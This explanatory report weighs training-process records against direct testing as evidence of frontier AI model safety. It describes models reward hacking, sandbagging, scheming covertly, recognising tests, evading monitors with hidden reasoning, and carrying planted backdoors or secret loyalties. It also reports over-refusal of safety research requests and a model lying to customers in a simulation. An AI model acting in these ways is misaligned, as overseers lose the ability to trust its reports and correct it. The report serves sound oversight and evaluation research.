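# Can Verifying How an AI Model Was Developed Replace Understanding What It Can Do?

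## Two kinds of evidence about an AI model

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable AI models and make claims about how safe those models are. Regulators, government institutes and independent testing organisations try to check these claims using two kinds of evidence. Process evidence is about how a company made its model: the data, the training code, the signals that rewarded or penalised the model's behaviour, the computing power, the decisions staff made during training and the procedures they followed. Direct evaluation means studying the model itself, by giving it tasks and watching what it does or by examining its internal workings.

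Outsiders have too little of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models. It also describes an "evaluation gap": a model's results on tests before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or its risk afterwards. So it is tempting to let one kind of evidence stand in for the other. A supervisor who could trust the records would not have to invent harder tests for every new model, and one who could trust the tests would not have to ask a company for its trade secrets. (The similar-sounding "process supervision" is something else, a training method that rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning.)

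### From raw data to a released model

A model of this kind is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values, called weights, that training adjusts. Engineers do not write the model's abilities in by hand. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes still do not know afterwards.

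Developers start by gathering text, images and other material from across the internet. They then delete duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content, which can include documents with dangerous technical knowledge. A supervisor could inspect the sources, the filters and a sample of what the filters removed.

The next stage is pretraining, which for a language model mostly means repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text while the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge and no settled way of behaving. A supervisor could check the training code, the logs from the chips and the total amount of computation ("compute"). Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI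 companies, suggests in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* looking at "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of learning. A raw count of operations would leave out efficiency, even though a better algorithm produces a stronger model on the same chips.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, some written by people and some by other models. These collections are much smaller than the pretraining data, small enough that a supervisor could read a fair sample.

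In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Each task takes place in an environment, such as a folder of faulty code or a simulated desktop computer. The grader can be a simple program that checks whether the code now runs, or a second model trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. The score is the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A supervisor can inspect the environments, the graders and the logged attempts, including the chain of thought, which is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act.

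Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model offered as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which training rewarded behavior that nobody intended to teach. A small share of the training tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and guessing something like "admin" earned a reward. Staff noticed this while reviewing training attempts, so the finding is process evidence. Anthropic then evaluated the model directly, with a test built from environments that had not shown the flaw in training. The model tried to guess its way in on every run, and in about 20% of runs it also tampered with its surroundings more seriously. Every other production Claude model in the comparison guessed too, so the test could not have traced the habit to particular training tasks without the review. The test was still needed to show how far the habit had spread. When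 Anthropic later audited all of its computer-use environments, it found that about half rewarded such hacks or left openings for them.

Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A supervisor who can run several of them can see roughly when a behaviour appeared or vanished. The developer also intervenes during training, by repairing a grader, going back to an earlier checkpoint or adding data to suppress an unwanted behaviour. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal for outside reviews of post-training, recommends a log of these interventions that records what the developer saw and what it did in response.

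The two kinds of evidence overlap. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data mixes, their training settings and even which checkpoint to release. A training record therefore contains many test results. A test on an intermediate checkpoint directly evaluates that checkpoint, but it is only part of the history of the model the company eventually releases.

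To release the model, the developer adds filters, tools and an interface. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a supervisor has to ask which configuration the testers used. A supervisor could also inspect the release decision and the monitoring that follows. The developer keeps updating the model after release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

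These records could be inaccurate, and a company could hand over only the ones that make it look good. One remedy is attestation, a signed or cryptographic statement that a particular computation or procedure took place. It can be as simple as an executive's signature. In hardware attestation, as Brundage and colleagues define it, chips produce cryptographically signed evidence of their identity, configuration and operating state. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs of whole training runs. But even a genuine attestation covers only the computation or procedure it names. An auditor still has to confirm that the company has left out no relevant system, training run or decision, which Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem."

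### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Direct evaluation examines a model's capabilities and its propensities. A capability is what the model can do when it, or someone using it, tries to complete a task, while a propensity is what the model tends to do when left to choose. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made this distinction early. It separates tests for dangerous capabilities, which show whether a model could cause extreme harm, from "alignment evaluations", which show whether it is inclined to.

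Models with similar capabilities can behave differently. *VirtualCrime* (2026) tested models on simulated criminal tasks and found that two with similar success had "over-harm" rates of 18.3% and 5.0%. A buyer trying to choose the safer model by capability score would have missed this difference.

Capability tests usually follow a sequence that Barnett and Thiergart describe. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to perform the tasks, and hold back release or further training if it succeeds. Evaluators can't let an amateur build a bioweapon to find out whether a model helps, so, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, they may instead test whether the model can help someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Failing the proxy task shows that a model is safe only if nobody could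 do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy.

It also holds only if the testers got the model to perform at its best, an effort called elicitation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some of the means, including better prompts, extra tools, supporting software, further training and more computation per answer. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might reach an adequate standard if they have better access than the misusers will, for instance to a version of the model without safety training. If the worry is a model acting by itself, evaluators need to find something close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett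 and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim to have found it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

Propensity tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, a weakness that more elicitation does not fix. This "evaluation awareness" has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). A model might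 also deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Examining a model's internals could in principle get around some of this, but outside evaluators mostly watch behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural evidence, reviews work by well-known evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. It finds that this work consists largely of task results, staged conflicts and attacks on safeguards, without corresponding evidence about the models' internal mechanisms.

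### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who ask whether process evidence can substitute for testing may have different proposals in mind. The most ambitious is full replacement, in which nobody needs to test the model if the company followed an approved process.

Partial replacement is the weaker claim that records can settle some safety questions and tests can settle others. Apollo Research's proposal gives an example about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend while hiding intentions or abilities. Tests on a checkpoint can catch a model scheming during the test, but they cannot establish whether it also schemed on its real training tasks and was rewarded for it, which would be considerably more worrying. Finding that out requires looking at the training data.

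The third proposal is triage, which uses facts about the development process to decide which models need which tests, though those facts do not settle any safety claim by themselves. EU law already does this. Under the AI Act, models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", a threshold that appears in the statement from the code's chairs on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of such models. Companies do something similar among themselves. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists planned increases in model size as one consideration in timing assessments and discusses how to identify training runs that deserve more extensive evaluation.

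These proposals need very different levels of reliability from the evidence. Full replacement requires a record that is reliable on every claim that matters. Triage can use a crude signal, provided that its errors mostly lead to unnecessary tests and seldom to missing ones. Partial replacement has to be judged claim by claim, and four examples show how widely the results vary.

| Safety claim | Process evidence | Direct evaluation |
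|---|---|---|
| The model cannot help make a pathogen | Records of which biology documents the developer filtered out | Knowledge tests, proxy tasks and trials with human novices, all with strong elicitation |
| Training did not reward it for deception | Graders, reward signals and logged training attempts | Tests can reveal deceptive habits, but hardly where they came from |
| It has no hidden loyalty (a concealed disposition to serve one person or group) | The origin of the data, and a list of who could change data or rewards | Searches for the trigger; examination of internals |
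| Its training used no more than a stated amount of compute | Chip logs, power records, hardware attestation | Almost nothing; strong performance is at most a hint |

For the pathogen claim, the filtering records are weak evidence because they show what the developer removed but not what the model can piece together from the rest. Anthropic relied on evaluations when it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The compute claim, by contrast, rests almost wholly on records. Both kinds of evidence seem weak for detecting hidden loyalty, because whoever planted it would presumably keep it out of the records and design it to stay dormant in tests.

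### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A clean record or a passed test is reassuring only to the extent that safe models produce it more often than dangerous ones do. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Suppose also that 95% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones have a clean process record, because a developer can follow the whole procedure and still end up with a dangerous model. Then 855 safe models and 80 dangerous ones have clean records. Learning that a model has a clean record therefore lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to 80 in 935, or about 8.6%.

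Now take a test that 95% of safe models pass and only 20% of dangerous ones. The models that pass are 855 safe and 20 dangerous, and the risk falls to 20 in 875, about 2.3%. Safe models do equally well on the record and the test, so the whole difference comes from how often a dangerous model slips through. In general:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (share of dangerous models that show the evidence ÷ share of safe models that show it)

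For the clean record the last factor is 0.84, and for the test it is 0.21. A factor of 1 would mean that the evidence is worthless. *VirtualCrime* reports a real example close to this. When the researchers questioned models about their conduct after the simulation, two Claude models with very different over-harm rates both refused at high rates under the stronger form of questioning, so a refusal did little to distinguish them.

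The same calculation works for unfavorable evidence, though here records and tests differ less. In the invented population, 20 dangerous models and 45 safe ones have a blemished record, so a blemish raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 31%. A failed test raises it to 64%. A record can therefore be well worth checking even if a clean one is barely reassuring, because a blemish would be a substantial warning.

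Using both kinds of evidence helps only if they miss different dangerous models. If a dangerous model's chance of having a clean record doesn't depend on whether it passes the test, 16 dangerous models get through both checks, alongside about 812 safe ones, and the risk drops to 1.9%. If all 20 of the dangerous models that pass the test also have clean records, checking the records as well leaves the risk at about 2.4%.

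Each safety claim needs its own pair of rates. For a claim about compute, the two kinds of evidence would swap roles, because a capability test provides almost no evidence about compute and a well-attested chip log might provide a lot. There is also no reason to think the invented 20% would hold for a model that recognises the test, or the invented 80% for a review that examines the actual rewards as well as the paperwork. The rest of this report considers what the real rates might be.

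## The case for judging how a model was made

Arguments for process evidence usually start from a weakness in testing finished models. Tests only sample a model's behaviour, so they reveal little about very rare failures. They could also miss a problem because the model is hiding it, because its signs faded before training ended, or because the developer planted it and concealed it. Training records help much more with some of these problems than with others. The researchers who made the classic case against testing doubted that records could do much better than tests on rare failures.

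### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose that a model fails on any single trial with an unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value the tester cannot reject solves the equation

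(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand trials with no failures put the bound at 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such trials, and a model that fails once in a million requests still fails a thousand times in a billion. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one prompt count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

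Two papers from 1993 made this point about software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a laboratory testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if it tested 10,000 copies. Testing would still take too long if programmers repaired faults as they appeared. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bug history of one experimental program and estimated that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the 23rd alone would take some 340,000 years to appear.

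Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should expect an even chance that it fails within the next 1,000. Only a strong prior belief can justify more confidence after the same test. In one of their examples, a program must have a median time to failure of a million hours but is tested for only a thousand, so the tester essentially has to believe before the test that it meets the requirement.

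Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good development method could justify such a belief, and found little support for the idea. Suppose that every use of a method has the same unknown chance of success, and that the method has succeeded n times out of n. Starting with no knowledge of that chance, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes in a row. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no way to measure that resemblance. The assumption is even harder to justify for an AI company that changes its data, algorithms and scale of training from one model to the next.

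They concluded that from the development method alone, "only modest claims can be supported". Adding a long failure-free test to a good method would help, though not dramatically. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that experiments cannot establish that a design method produces ultrareliable systems. A supervisor who replaces testing for extreme reliability with process evidence therefore faces the same shortage of data, because showing that a process works also requires a track record.

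Littlewood and Strigini also criticised the guidance for certifying airliner software, which acknowledged that nobody could measure the required reliability and then relied on good practice and documentation instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they still held that good practice does not guarantee an ultrareliable system, and they warned against retreating into schemes that reward compliance and discourage learning. They thought process evidence was better used to judge the probability that a program has no faults, because recommended practices are meant to remove faults altogether. Such evidence bears only indirectly on how often a faulty program fails. The idea may also apply to narrow claims about language models, though nobody would call a whole model faultless. If a developer could show that nobody ever trained a secret trigger phrase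 into a model, that would rule out one source of failure, whereas millions of tests could only put a bound on how often it causes failures.

Testers can fairly reply that AI models are much easier to test in bulk than aircraft. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Some AI risks are roughly like this, since real opportunities for a model to sabotage something important may be rare, while simulated ones are easy to run. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation and the checking of its answers could be trusted. That doubt is greater with AI, because a model may recognise that it is in a simulation.

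The 3/n bound also matters much less for claims about capabilities, because one success under strong elicitation shows that a model can do a task, however often it fails. The bound is mainly a problem for claims about propensity, such as the claim that a model will almost never sabotage its user's work.

### A model that wants to pass

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued that checking a model for deception could be harder than preventing it. He was worried about a model that tries to deceive whatever tests it faces, either because it has its own goals and is pretending to cooperate, or because it is predicting what such a model would do. A tester has to outwit a capable model to catch the deception, while a developer who finds a training method under which deception never arises might not have to outwit anything. A supervisor who relied only on behavioural tests would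 then have picked the harder job. Hubinger also feared that such a standard would persist, and that companies would have little reason to work on the underlying problem once passing the test had come to mean "safe".

He did not extend this pessimism to capability tests, because developers can train a model directly on the tested task. A model that hides its ability then scores badly, and training pushes it to reveal what it can do. To resist, it would need a sophisticated way to manipulate its own training. Training puts no such pressure on a deceptive model that acts well-behaved, because such a model already scores as well as an honest one.

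Hubinger proposed evaluating whether a developer understands its model well enough to explain what sort of model it got and why. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. He thought the public would find this reasonable, since other industries do not normally deploy powerful systems that nobody understands.

Hubinger admitted that nobody knows what it would take to prove such understanding, which he called a major obstacle. The existing techniques he considered all fell short. Causal scrubbing, for example, tests an explanation of a network's internal workings by disturbing the parts the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that declares the whole network relevant would therefore pass. Another idea was to have developers fix an unwanted behaviour by removing the training data that caused it. This is harder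 to do without understanding the model than training the behaviour away with new data, but he agreed that retraining the largest models this way would cost too much. He also wanted to keep behavioural tests, both to measure capabilities and because they might catch an early deceptive model that researchers could then study.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview contains a small example of the understanding he had in mind. Anthropic's models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between two kinds of training data, showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts caused the refusals, and corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. This is much better evidence of understanding than a lower refusal rate alone, because a company can lower the rate without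 knowing what caused the refusals.

The same report also gives reasons to doubt Hubinger's premise that prevention avoids having to outwit an adversary. Anthropic expects post-training data to show signs of misalignment when training directly rewards bad behaviour, or when a narrow bad habit spreads into others. It does not expect to see signs when bad behaviour survives from pretraining, when individually harmless examples add up to a harmful lesson, or when a deceptive model deliberately produces innocent-looking training data. In the last case, the model is already deceptive during training, so a reviewer of the records has to outwit it just as a tester does. Hubinger's advantage would then hold only for records of what happened before the deception began.

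Even with full access to the records, Anthropic could not predict how Mythos Preview would behave either. The company acknowledges that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. While monitoring training, it had found loosely similar cases of reward hacking, in which a model collects reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader, but staff could not tell how this would carry over to real use.

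### Signs that appear early and fade

In its July 2026 case for outside reviews of training, Apollo Research grants that, in principle, only the released model matters. If an early checkpoint used slurs and the final one does not, a supervisor can test the final one and ignore the history. The history becomes useful when a claim about the final model is hard to verify from the model itself but feasible to verify during training.

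Apollo thinks scheming is such a case. A scheming model escapes detection only if neither its actions nor its reasoning gives it away. It must be competently covert, meaning that it chooses well when to misbehave and does nothing blatant while oversight is effective. Its reasoning must also be obfuscated, meaning that people cannot understand it well enough to form good hypotheses about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Training can obscure the reasoning without the model intending it.

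Both conditions probably take time to develop. In the scenario Apollo finds most plausible, a model learns to pursue goals over long tasks, and on some tasks it would earn less reward by following a goal its developers did not intend. It tries playing along instead, and training rewards this. At first the strategy is difficult, so the model works it out in its chain of thought. With repetition it needs fewer words, and penalties on long reasoning encourage it to write less. Training a model to give helpful and harmless answers can also soften how it phrases its thoughts, and a developer who finds alarming reasoning has a motive to train the model to produce reasoning that looks better. A model that misjudges the oversight and gets caught will also be more cautious next time, which makes it harder for a tester to lure into misbehaving.

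The author sees a more than roughly 50% chance that scheming would be detectable at some point in post-training but much harder to detect in the final checkpoint. The author is less confident that the written reasoning would fade than that the behaviour would change. The estimate depends on schemers emerging in post-training. If scheming arose during pretraining, which the author considers unlikely, reviewing the training run would offer no advantage.

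Some of the steps have empirical support. OpenAI saw reasoning about graders and oversight increase, and recommends studying it throughout training because models may not keep putting it into words. Apollo reports that, on its tests for covert actions, GPT-5.6 said less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, and suggests that models now recognise tests too easily to need to say so. The drop could also mean that the newer model noticed fewer tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to reward-hack. The chain of thought matched what the model did in the run without a "KL penalty", a common setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point, but not in the run with one. Two runs are thin evidence, but if the finding holds, the training configuration could help a reviewer judge how far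 to trust a model's reasoning.

Monitoring might still miss the signs while they lasted. Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, and the component flagged about 90% of them often enough that staff would have treated them as severe issues. When Mythos Preview rewrote reliably detected examples to make them less conspicuous, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. These tests provide some of the few measured miss rates for any kind of process evidence, but they cover reward hacking, which is easier to recognise than scheming.

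Apollo's reasoning is stronger when someone planted the fault deliberately. A company could give a model a secret loyalty by training it to insert weaknesses when it works on a rival's code, or to tilt its policy advice slightly towards a sponsor. A tester would have to guess the trigger in the first case and demonstrate a faint statistical bias in the second. A company could also train a model to sandbag, so that it underperforms on AI research tasks unless the prompt contains a password. It might do this to hide the ability from competitors or to avoid government scrutiny. These faults have to be trained in, so Apollo expects a secret loyalty to appear in some of the training data and says that the password and the underperformance must appear there. Apollo is less sure that training would expose a model that sandbags on its own initiative.

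Apollo concedes that schemers would no longer be a concern if interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, became good enough to detect them directly. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools detected that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, even though the model had written nothing about it. So the tools can already recover some of what a chain of thought leaves out. But detecting a suspicion is much easier than detecting a hidden long-term goal, and nobody has a real schemer to check the tools on.

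### Graders that could read the reasoning

Several developers have later found that their training could have taught models to leave signs of misbehavior out of their written reasoning. Many safety arguments treat this reasoning, the chain of thought, as a fairly accurate record of what a model is trying to do. If a grader can read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, a model that writes "I will fake this result" may lose reward for writing it. The model could then learn to stop faking results, or just to stop mentioning that it does. In the second case, innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence that the model is behaving well, and a tester who saw only the finished model would have trouble telling which had happened.

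Anthropic's risk report discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating graphical interfaces, doing office work and solving a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

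*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes an earlier, separate error that exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples during the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. The reasoning of Opus 4 had also reached the oversight signal, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to prevent it. Redwood thinks staff could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received, if they knew what to look for.

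If 8% of examples are faulty, a random sample of 100 will almost always include a faulty one, because the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. But the smaller error had at most a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. The 3/n bound applies to samples of records just as it does to tests, so ruling out a fault rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean examples. Records have the advantage that a program can check all of them. Redwood suggests another automatic check, which is to change only the chain of thought in a sample of attempts and see whether the reward changes.

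OpenAI found the same problem by building a system to detect such exposure and scanning its past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that 1.5% of attempts were affected for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI then investigated whether the exposure did any harm. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and a score for how well outsiders can monitor the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the score was unaffected.

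The reviewer found this largely reassuring and said it removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these measurements to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a power-seeking goal in one attempt in a thousand and lost reward each time. It could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer thought it unlikely, perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such concerning statements. An outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total to estimate the risk properly, but OpenAI treats that as commercially sensitive.

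These cases are good evidence that process records can contain safety-relevant facts that tests would probably miss. But the records are of little use until somebody checks them, since Anthropic's larger error had already affected two earlier models. The records also showed only that the exposure had happened, and OpenAI still had to evaluate models to find out whether it mattered.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

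The most rigorous argument concerns a dishonest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on every sample the bank tries. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the program approves it, and the company sells this service to applicants.

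In their definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier that labels each input −1 or 1. The dishonest procedure produces a classifier and a secret key. Given the key and almost any input, a second algorithm quickly finds a nearby input that the classifier gives the opposite label. This backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, no practical one) can tell the dishonest classifier from an honest one better than by guessing.

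They proved two main results. The first covers "black-box" testers, who can run the model but not look inside it. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then every training procedure can be given an undetectable backdoor of this kind. The construction adds a checker for digital signatures to the model. When part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker sets the output. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The construction works for any model and relies on an assumption that most of modern cryptography shares, but it does not hide the checker from someone who reads the weights.

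The second result covers "white-box" testers, who have the complete model, its training data and even the random numbers used to make it. It applies to much simpler systems, such as a network with a single hidden layer of cosine functions, known as random Fourier features. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows the procedure but draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. Anyone who could efficiently detect the pattern could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called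 sparse PCA.

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result shows that no general method can guarantee to find every backdoor from a model's weights, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. It does not show that undetectable backdoors exist in today's language models, such as Claude or GPT, which have many layers, all adjusted by training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Users can also disable some backdoors without detecting them, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This works against backdoors that depend on very small changes to the input, but the user has to know roughly how small the changes are, and a trainer who anticipates the noise can design around it.

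A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), narrows the threat from attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognise the secret trigger condition from such examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the condition too. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Both attacker and defender succeeded when the key was simple and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which access to the weights does not provide. The result also does not cover other attacks, including manipulated randomness and direct editing of the weights, and neither would a review of the training data alone.

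Verified randomness would block the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the dishonest trainer manipulates only the random numbers. A proof that the trainer ran the right code on the right data would not be enough, since both are genuine. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Each remedy has to be part of a proof that the whole computation followed the agreed procedure, and producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

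Even then, the protection applies when a client specifies the training procedure and pays someone else to run it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem considerably harder when the trainer also contributes the expertise, and they left that case to future work. Frontier AI companies fall into that case because they choose the architecture, data and training method themselves, so a supervisor has no independently agreed procedure to check their training against.

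## The case for testing the finished model

A model causes harm through how it behaves in use, however it was trained. A training record helps a supervisor only as far as it lets them predict that behaviour, and the prediction can be wrong even when the record is complete and accurate. A supervisor who tests the model itself relies much less on such predictions.

A model's training history adds nothing for properties that are easy to bring out in a test. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software when asked, it can write such attacks, however carefully the developer filtered its training data. Apollo Research accepts this and wants to look at training history only for properties that are hard to establish from the finished model.

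The development record also ends before people add tools, instructions, further fine-tuning and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model work through long tasks), which partly determine what the model can do. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on tasks that each paired a long, ordinary job with a harmful side job. Anthropic instructed it to do both without arousing the suspicion of a weaker model that monitored it. With the same training history throughout, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its extended reasoning, 16% with extended reasoning switched off, and 46% when it could plan on a scratchpad hidden from the monitor.

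Instructions that customers write after training can also affect how a model behaves, and no training record could list them. The testing company Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, instructing it to do what it took to maximise profits and telling it that only its final bank balance would count. The model fixed prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic is unsure how much the instructions contributed, but it advised developers to be more careful with such instructions than they had been with earlier models.

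One training run can also lead to several products, as it did with Fable and Mythos. Methods for getting more out of a model also keep improving after its release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends repeating capability tests as these methods improve. Retesting only helps if the company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can still restrict access when a new test goes badly, because it cannot take back weights it has published.

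### What software engineers asked for

A US National Research Council committee shared Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about judging a program by its development method. Its report, *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), examined software whose failures can kill people, such as software used in aircraft and hospitals. The committee found too little data to show that any particular development method makes software dependable. It concluded that nobody should declare a system dependable because of the method used to build it, and called claims of extraordinary dependability on that basis "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible."

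The National Research Council committee explained why judging products by the process that made them, as factories do, works less well for software. A production line turns out thousands of nearly identical items, so inspecting a sample gives a good idea of the rest, but software engineers rarely make the same thing twice. Better processes can lead to better programs, but the committee thought the correlation too weak to count as evidence, since even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Frontier AI models are closer to software than to factory goods, because companies make few of them and change the recipe each time.

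The committee wanted the developer to carry the burden of proof by stating exactly what the system should do in the world and under what assumptions, then presenting evidence that an independent reviewer could assess. For a radiotherapy machine, one claim might be that the beam never exceeds a certain intensity, supported by extensive tests of a mechanical interlock. By contrast, the avionics standard DO-178 prescribes demanding test coverage for the most critical software. The committee warned that producers can follow such a standard and then claim dependability without any direct evidence that the product has the required properties. *A direct path to dependable software*, an article from the same school of thought, adds that direct evidence is more credible because the argument no longer depends on whether the recommended practices are effective.

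The committee's example of an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993 shows why it wanted claims about the world. The software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gears were under compression, which was meant to show that the aircraft was on the ground. In heavy wind, the aircraft slid along the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification, so a reviewer comparing the two would have found nothing wrong.

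The committee still saw several uses for process. Developers need documented procedures and auditable records to preserve what the committee called the chain of evidence, which includes showing that the software in the field is the same software that was tested. Evaluators also need to judge the organisation behind the evidence by its track record, its staff's qualifications and how willingly it provides this information. The committee considered a rigorous process essential for all this, but not evidence of dependability in itself.

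AI testers already depend on records that link the checkpoints they test to the released model. Apollo worked with early checkpoints of Opus 4.6, and the UK AI Security Institute did most of its testing on a snapshot from before the release. Anthropic also ran its trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot, and compared automated test scores to argue that the released model had similar abilities. Without reliable records, an outsider couldn't tell whether any of these results applied to the released model.

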